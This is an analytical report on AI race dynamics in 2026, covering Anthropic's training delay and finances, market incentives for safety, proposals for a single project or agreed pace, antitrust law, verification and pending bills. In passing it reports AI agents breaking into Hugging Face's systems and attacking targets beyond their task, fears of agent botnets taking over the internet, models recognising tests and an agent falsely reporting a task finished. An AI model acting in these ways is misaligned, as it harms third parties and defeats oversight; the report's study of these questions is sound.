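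Money and politics may have contributed to Anthropic's decision to delay training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, points out that Amodei's essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, after the company had raised capital and its founders had secured voting control. Amodei used the essay to propose legislation that would slow every developer, and Democrats who had promised to regulate AI were about to take over the House. A costly delay made the proposal more credible. The delay could also have freed chips for paying customers, though Anthropic didn't give this as a reason.

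Rivalry might also explain part of the restraint. OpenAI had already paused training and held back a model, which made it less risky for Anthropic to slow down. This would fit Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms respond to each other's pace, and the experiment, in which volunteers were more likely to play safe after their rival did. But the July break-in and the rapid rise in hacking ability alarmed both companies, so each might have slowed down even if the other had not. One way to tell these explanations apart would be to see whether Anthropic kept waiting after OpenAI resumed at full speed.

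Holding back a release is weaker evidence of care if the company keeps using the model internally. Mills reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that people inside them were debating whether to keep future models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

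## How money steers the direction of research

Delaying a model changes when a developer learns something, but not necessarily what it tries to learn. Suppose two industries each produce a better generation of models every year, but one concentrates on making models better programmers and the other on finding out why models behave as they do. After five years, they have moved equally fast but know quite different things. The repair in the six-month example is possible only because somebody had already worked out how to fix that kind of safeguard.

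The argument that money pulls research away from safety has four premises:

1. Frontier research needs a great deal of computing power.
2. Somebody has to pay for it.
3. Investors and suppliers provide the money and machines because they expect sales.
4. Some safety work adds nothing to sales.

If these claims are true, developers will do less of that safety work than of research that is equally valuable to the public but also sells.

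### What Anthropic earns and owes

Citing the filings for Anthropic's stock market listing, Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026. That was about 60% of its revenue and four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers.

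Sales are growing fast enough to pay for much of this. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, about 12 times that of a year earlier. But quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed computing power bought under short contracts, which costs much more than power bought years ahead. Most of the $23.3 billion net loss is an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares, so the loss is less serious than it looks.

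Anthropic has also committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic had $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and credit, so it can meet these commitments only by selling far more or raising more money. It told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

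Large technology companies are the suppliers in many of these contracts. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $475 billion on cloud computing, including at least $389.9 billion with Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX. These suppliers' own investment depends partly on AI developers' sales, although Alphabet and SpaceX also develop competing models.

A few companies hold most of the market, but their sales aren't secure. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs. Those shares may have changed because the market has grown so much since then. Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little notice. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter partly to users' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

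Prices are also falling. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 5% of second-quarter revenue. Open-weight models push prices down further. They are only six or seven months behind, so a developer has little time to charge a high price for an ability before customers can get something similar almost free.

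### Why long contracts make a pause expensive

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer loses $10 billion in sales by holding back a model for six months. If it rents its computers by the month, it can stop renting the ones it no longer needs and save $7 billion, so the delay costs it $3 billion. If it has signed a ten-year contract, it still has to pay the $7 billion, so the delay costs it the full $10 billion.

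The Decoder reports that Anthropic would like developers to be able to slow down or pause so that alignment research and society can keep up. Each long-term contract makes slowing down or pausing more expensive for Anthropic.

The effect has limits. A developer can use idle machines to serve its older models or do safety research, and the research costs very little extra because the developer has already paid for the machines. Anthropic's commitments didn't stop it from putting off pre-training for six weeks in November. A company with $146.6 billion available can afford a short delay. It would have much more trouble with a year of flat sales, because it signed its contracts on the assumption that sales would grow.

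### What gets favoured

Programming is the clearest example of research following sales. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* put coding at about 44% of the traffic from customers' own software and 36% of use on Anthropic's website, in figures that probably date from 2025. Demand has grown since then. Anthropic looked at GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and found that the share of projects with signs of work by coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

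Programming is also easy to train for, because a computer can check the results. Suppose a developer rewards a model for good answers over a million attempts. Checking them all costs $1,000 if an automatic test costs a tenth of a cent per attempt, but $50 million if an expert has to spend $50 of time on each. Abilities that are cheap to test will therefore tend to improve faster, even if customers want the others just as much. It is very hard to design a cheap test of whether a model would behave well when it had a real chance to escape oversight, partly because models increasingly recognise tests.

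Automating AI research has two advantages for a developer. Much of the work is programming, and the developer can often measure whether a change made a model better or cheaper. The developer is also its own first customer. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that this automation is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

An automated researcher could also work on safety. But a developer can more easily trust it to make a program run faster, which is simple to measure, than to judge whether a new model is honest. Safety research could therefore fall further behind even if managers gave it the same share of computing power.

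### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic estimates that by August 2026 Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. IT之家's Chinese report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into 542 groups and subgroups. Claude analyzed how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated the work was. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it entirely alone.

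The obvious weakness is that Claude was grading Claude. The figure also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because researchers still have to wait for scarce chips.

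Other evidence from Anthropic points to rapid change. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, at difficult points in real projects, Claude matched a human researcher's judgement about what to do next 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company thought in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. By November, both Anthropic and METR estimated a speedup of about two times, though METR cautioned that much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

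Google DeepMind's account is more modest. In its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), the laboratory found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. Yet in an interview the following month, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he also linked it to the faster launch schedule.

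The two statements from Google DeepMind are compatible if AI makes many tasks easier without yet shortening the whole process much. They also had different audiences. A company that reports a large acceleration in a safety report might have to add safeguards, whereas the same claim in an interview could impress customers and recruits. Anthropic may be further along than Google DeepMind, but the comparison is rough because counting the tasks that AI leads is different from measuring how quickly new models arrive.

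### How much effort goes into safety

Measures of a company's safety effort can differ widely. If 200 of a developer's 1,000 researchers work on safety and use 4% of its computing power, its safety effort is 20% measured by researchers but 4% measured by computing power.

Computing power is the easiest resource to measure exactly. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they divide it, and gave Anthropic's own figures for one week, July 13 to 20. A large training run that week would have reduced safety's share even if safety researchers did just as much work. Anthropic also points out that safety research usually needs much less computing power than frontier training, so a small share doesn't necessarily mean neglect.

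Companies may also fail to deliver the resources they promise to safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years to research how to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and sources told Fortune that the team had never received close to that amount.

The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated that about 2% of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 were about safety. The estimate is old and leaves out research that companies don't publish. Counting papers also gives minor and major results equal weight.

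Counting staff would capture work that needs little computing power and never leads to a paper, but the count depends on job titles. An engineer who trains a model to follow instructions might be a safety researcher at one company and a product developer at another. None of these measures includes all the routine work of supervising AI agents. At Anthropic, automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further checks, and about 50 of these go to a person. So few may reach a person because the filtering is good or because there are too few reviewers, and it is impossible to tell which from these numbers alone.

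### When customers pay for safety

There is a good case that the market already pays for much of the safety work that matters. A bank won't let a model handle its customers' accounts if the model invents transactions or obeys a fraudster. Businesses that paid by usage supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so unreliable models would quickly cost it money. eWeek reported that nearly eight in ten business interactions with Claude were automated, so there is often nobody to catch a mistake before it does harm. Failures can also cost a company money through lawsuits and bad publicity.

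Some safety methods, such as training a model to follow instructions, also improve the product. Research on detecting deception could help a customer find out why an agent reported an unfinished task as finished. On this view, the fourth premise applies to much less work than it seems to, and growing sales give developers more money for safety than a small, cautious industry could have had.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out when this happens and who does the work. In the model, one AI provider sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency loses money or reputation. The provider loses nothing directly, but it can charge the agencies more for a safer model. Both sides can reduce accidents by paying for more safety training data. An agency's cost for each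 unit of business is

*a* + *b* ÷ (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*.

Here *k* is the agency's own data and *n* is the provider's. The provider's data help every agency but suit each one's task less well, so *ρ* is between 0 and 1. *a* is the cost that would remain even with perfect training, *b* is the cost that more data can reduce, and *β* measures how quickly accidents fall as data increase.

Each agency has a level of protection that is worth paying for. If the provider supplies part of it, the agency adds only the rest. Take 20 agencies that each want 12 units of protection, where every item of data costs the same and *ρ* is one half, so that the provider's *n* items are worth √*n* units to each agency. Suppose also that agencies pay a fixed subscription and that bargaining gives the provider half of whatever its data save them. These settings are invented, but the model then gives the following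 results:

| | Provider's data | Protection from the provider | Added by each agency | Total data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the market produces | 25 items | 5 units | 7 units | 165 items |
| What is cheapest for everyone together | 100 items | 10 units | 2 units | 140 items |

The agencies are equally safe in both cases, but the market wastes 25 items' worth of money. The provider stops early because it would pay for all the extra data and receive only half the saving. If 60 agencies wanted the same protection, the work would be much more worthwhile for the provider. It would supply nearly 13 units itself, and the agencies would leave safety entirely to it.

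Competition between the agencies usually raises their spending on safety above the level that would maximise the industry's profit, since a safer agency can take customers from the others. Very strong competition can have the opposite effect because it leaves them too little profit to protect. Tsoy finds that providers invest less when they charge by use than when they charge a subscription, and Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging for use.

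Dividing existing liability differently between the provider and the agencies changes only the fees, because the provider passes its share on. New fines raise spending on safety if more data can prevent most accidents, but otherwise they may mainly make the business less profitable. A legal minimum never lowers safety in the model, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

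Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the formula shows fairly clearly why the result doesn't extend to them. An agency pays only to prevent accidents that cost it something. If a stranger used the same AI model to make a pathogen, the agency would lose no more than its competitors. For that kind of harm *b* is close to zero, so the agencies want almost no protection and the provider can charge almost nothing for it. A developer may still work to prevent such harm out of conviction, or because it fears regulation or its own ruin, but it can't expect its customers to pay for that work.

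## Fewer developers, or an agreed pace

If customers won't pay to prevent a catastrophe, and a developer that funds prevention on its own may fall behind, the remaining option is to change the competition. Mergers or a single national or allied project could reduce the number of developers. The same developers could agree to move more slowly, or a government could impose the same rules on all of them.

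These remedies remove different premises of the race argument. A single project has nobody to beat, at least within the countries that take part, so going faster no longer raises its chance of being first. An agreed pace has the same effect while everyone keeps to it, but each company is still tempted to cheat because the prize for winning remains. Imposed rules remove the premise that nobody can enforce restraint, but only where the government has authority. None of these remedies reduces the time or money that care takes, or confines a disaster to the company that caused it.

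### The case for a single project

A merger is the most modest way to reduce the number of developers. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, development is safer and slower when fewer developers hold the same resources. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. But OpenAI and Anthropic are now almost level, so it isn't clear which should assist the other, and competition authorities would probably challenge a merger between them.

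Governments could go much further. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach artificial general intelligence. The commission mainly wanted the United States to get there first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues more from safety for a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments. The partnership would begin with a pilot, get more money if that went well, absorb the remaining frontier projects and eventually negotiate with adversaries. Countries and companies would join to get access to advanced chips. Belfield argues that such a project could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single state.

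A single project would also have a longer lead. In the six-month example, the nearest rival is four months behind, so the leading company loses first place if it stops to repair its safeguards. If that rival belonged to the same project and the nearest outsider was a Chinese developer seven months behind, the project could finish the repair and still be a month ahead. Governments could also concentrate their security help on a few sites instead of spreading it over several companies.

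Belfield thinks a government could control frontier training because so few companies make the necessary equipment. Many steps in the supply chain for AI chips have one to three suppliers, while each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has six to 59 manufacturers. Belfield acknowledges that this works only if progress keeps depending on huge concentrations of chips. He also expected rising costs to make frontier training too expensive for almost every company, but Anthropic's enormous spending commitments suggest that cost alone may not lead companies to form a joint project.

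### The case against it

The main objection to a single project is that it would give too much power to whoever ran it. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), concluded that centralising development would probably be a mistake, mainly for this reason. If one project had the only models able to do most research, its leaders would face no comparable competitor.

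Rivals also keep one another in check. Anthropic looked for break-ins by its own models only after Hugging Face and OpenAI had disclosed theirs. OpenAI's staff could overturn their board's decision in 2023 because Microsoft had offered them jobs. An employee who objected to the only frontier project would have no rival to move to. Bringing allies into that project would help, since an abuse would then require several governments to tolerate it, but the country that hosted the computers would still have most of the control.

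A national project could also intensify the race between states. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that a state's open bid for dominance through AI could lead its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Hadshar and Davidson thought the effects on racing and security were uncertain. A government can guard one project better than several companies can guard themselves, but foreign intelligence services would try harder to get into it, and a single theft could give them everything the project had developed.

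A single project would be safer than a race only if somebody outside its leadership could stop it, and nobody has yet described an institution that clearly could.

### The July letter and the September plan

Most of the debate in 2026 was about keeping several developers and slowing them all down. On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. They said competition put each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

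Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, and stressed that it was not a call to slow down immediately. The letter later reached 1,171 signers, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

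Amodei went further on September 12, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow down now, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems had behaved like a devoted collective, attacking targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

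The plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Companies could take these steps out of order, and training would continue throughout.

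Amodei also answered an old objection to slowing down, that nobody would know what to do with the time. Amodei thought the objection was right in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have revealed little about dangerous ones. Current models can do both, and researchers can learn from them. An extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, but a company could also use the time to prepare for rapid development once the limit ended.

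### The replies

The other leaders responded quickly, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. By early afternoon, Sam Altman had agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development. That evening Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

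In an interview released the same day, Altman said OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This was more concrete than a message of support, since it delayed a chance to raise money. But OpenAI could still raise money privately, and staying private did not commit it to training any model more slowly. Anthropic listed its shares two months after the interview.

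Others refused to join. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Mark Zuckerberg distanced Meta from the talks, although its chief scientist had signed the July letter. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said the industry needed no new laws. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to a handful of companies controlling it. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favoured them.

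President Trump at first dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity, the Associated Press reported on September 14 in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Two weeks later he met the companies' leaders at the White House. Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord created no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

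The administration's actions have since become somewhat stricter than its language. Its Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). But in November the president told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

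### The Paris Call

On November 9 the French presidency published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), whose signers accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The same text appears in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Six countries and ten companies signed, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

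The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate", shared warnings about serious incidents, and mechanisms for shutting models down. But they set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the agreement lacks effective enforcement. The agreement also does little about racing, because a company could keep every promise and still develop models as fast as it liked.

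### What had changed by December

The table compares what people endorsed with what they had done by early December.

| Proposal | Who endorsed it | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for pacing AI | 1,171 employees, with official support from Anthropic and OpenAI | The two companies were sharing data on how fast their models improve |
| A slower pace | Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis | OpenAI and Anthropic had each delayed some work, but had not agreed on a limit |
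| Evaluators with access close to an employee's | Anthropic and OpenAI | METR had this access at Anthropic; four organisations had narrower access at OpenAI |
| Outside audits | Trump and six companies | Developers had until December 31 to hire auditors |
| Shared warnings and shutdown mechanisms | The signers of the Paris Call | The signers had set no deadlines |

The data exchange is the closest rivals have come to agreeing on a pace. But Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reports that the two companies disagree about how to measure progress and when to slow down. Without a common measure, each could believe that it was keeping to an agreed pace and that the other was not.

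### Why competitors can't simply agree

Under competition law, an agreement between rivals to hold back production is highly suspect, because it usually helps them at their customers' expense. Suppose two developers each plan to spend an extra $10 billion to release a model a year sooner, mainly to win customers from each other. If both agree to wait, each saves the money and keeps its customers, who get the better model a year later. The companies gain whether or not the model is dangerous, so a court can't infer from the agreement that they were worried about safety.

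In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing and plain limits on output, without weighing their benefits. They judge others by their overall effect on competition. A joint slowdown could fall into either group, depending on its terms. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* ("The AI giants want to slow down"), reports that American specialists feared such a slowdown would be an illegal agreement.

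Safety is not a reliable defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good, and any exceptions are up to Congress.

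European Union law addresses this more directly. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit or control "technical development". An agreement is exempt if it promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers held back a protective technology, which is roughly the opposite of pacing, but the case shows that companies can break the law by agreeing on how far to develop a technology, even if they never discuss prices.

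Developers can still generally research safety jointly, write common tests and warn one another about attacks, as long as they don't use these contacts to coordinate prices or release dates. Each can also slow down alone, and American law protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. Sharing data on the progress of unreleased models is riskier, because a competitor could use it to plan its next release. An independent evaluator could reduce that risk by collecting the data and publishing only a summary.

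Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei thought some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Both can be right, since an agreement between companies to use the same safety test is much easier to defend legally than an agreement to limit how fast they develop AI.

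The developers' critics distrust the request for an antitrust exemption, which *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls "a ruse". A broad exemption could let the largest companies protect their position. Congress could reduce this danger by limiting the exemption to a fixed period and to agreements that a public authority had approved, and by excluding agreements on prices or customers. The Defense Production Act already offers a model. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under certain voluntary agreements that the government has approved. A law that set the pace itself would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement with each other.

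### What an agreement would have to check

Developers that agreed to slow down would want to know whether the others were keeping their word, which would require checking how much computing power each one had, what it was training, and how it used its models internally. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how states could make these checks when a well-funded government might be trying to cheat.

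**Computing power.** Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. This needs no new technology, only permission to enter. Chips could instead report their location, for example through how quickly they respond to servers around the world. But somebody who extracted a chip's secret key could make it appear to be elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for hidden data centres.

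Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to rule out a forbidden training run. One method is to account for the time each chip spends working, but the more computing power a developer has, the easier it is to hide a run of a given size. A developer with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. To rule out a run that takes 20 million, inspectors would have to account for more than 52 million, or about 72% of the total. If the developer had a million chips, they would have to account for more than 700 million out of 720 million, or about 97%.

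Spreading training over many sites makes it even easier to hide, so inspectors might have to monitor centres with as few as 5,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart find it especially promising to connect chips in groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could then answer questions in text, but groups could not efficiently exchange the much larger amounts of data needed to train a model together. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see the company's code.

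A limit on computing power would also weaken over time, because better methods let developers achieve more with the same chips. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit or find a way to measure capability directly, something OpenAI and Anthropic already disagree about.

An agreement to slow automated AI research would have to cover how developers use models internally as well as how they train them. Monitors would need to know about every running copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing the weights so that they can't leave a data centre, then watching that centre closely. Good security makes an agreement easier to verify because monitors can't track stolen copies.

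Interviews, whistleblowers and embedded evaluators could provide some of this information now. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that most of the technical methods needed years of research, and the signers of the July letter still thought the world lacked the tools. American developers could probably begin with inspections and evaluators, but an agreement between hostile states would need much stronger evidence.

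### The difficulty over China

Amodei accepts that American developers can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. If that lead is seven months and American developers move at half speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 14 months. It could last longer, because Chinese developers have relied partly on distilling American models and would have less to copy. It could end sooner if they stole weights or research secrets.

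Limits on chip exports could give American developers more time. Anthropic argues in a policy paper that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid "squandering" their advantage. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China* cites Anthropic's estimate that Huawei would have about 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026. Scher and Thiergart suggest that domestic regulation might be enough for a while, without a treaty, if export controls and very strong security kept frontier development inside the United States.

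The same policy gives China less reason to sign an agreement. If both countries slowed down while the United States kept its advantage in chips, Chinese officials would see the agreement as a way to hold China in second place. Belfield would offer advanced chips to countries that accepted international inspection, but that would mean giving up the controls Amodei wants to keep. Inspection would also have to be mutual, so American companies would have to admit foreign inspectors to data centres they are trying to protect from foreign spies.

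Amodei therefore proposed starting with easier agreements. The most feasible would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with a deterrent. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it wouldn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

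### The bills before Congress

Rules imposed on every developer would solve the problem of trust between American companies. In a September 16 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked for compulsory independent audits and for binding standards set by the government rather than by AI companies. They said voluntary promises would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

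Congress had three main proposals before it in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
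| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, including for internal use |
| Limits on the pace of progress | None directly | None directly | The government could require them |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to imposing a pace. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow, or how much computing power and other inputs go into a model. It could also require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable if their models unintentionally harmed third parties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most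 of the act would not take effect for 18 months. At the pace Anthropic and METR estimate, AI could advance as much in that time as it would have in three years at the earlier rate.

Passage is far from certain. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. The original FRONTIER Act was bipartisan in July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), but its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revised version. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17. Democrats will control the House from January, but a bill would still have to pass the Senate and get either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

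The companies' lobbying is also in dispute. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was. A month later Amodei proposed a law with speed limits. Anthropic may have changed its mind or been trying to find something Congress would pass, but lawmakers have reason to judge the company by the bill text it supports.

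### The case against slowing down

Zuckerberg argues that coordination is unnecessary because each company already has the responsibility, incentive and freedom to move at a safe pace, and faces "significant liability" if its models cause harm. Huang likewise trusts market forces, though his company, Nvidia, sells the chips and so has an interest in rapid growth. Their argument is good for faults that customers notice but weak for catastrophes.

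Slowing AI development by even a year could also lead to many deaths if AI would have brought cures forward. Amodei, who wants to slow down, writes of a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The strength of this objection depends on whether a slower pace delays medicine as much as it delays dangerous abilities. Much of the benefit may come from applying existing models, which pacing would still allow.

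Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer another alternative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they think AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable it becomes. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. They call for reforming institutions and describe society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected defence.

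If they are right, slowing frontier AI development would achieve less than its supporters hope, while better defences are useful however fast AI advances. A hospital that fixes flaws in its software is safer from a criminal using an American model, a Chinese one or a stolen copy, and it can start without anyone else's agreement. Improving defences also avoids giving a few companies or officials the power to set the pace of AI development.

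The disagreement is sharpest over harms that can occur before institutions adopt AI. Hugging Face had not deployed the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems. Defenders can repair software once they know its weaknesses, but some repairs take longer than the few months between one model and the next, and no hospital can prepare for every engineered pathogen. Resilience and pacing work better together against such dangers, because slower development of frontier models gives defenders more time to finish repairs.
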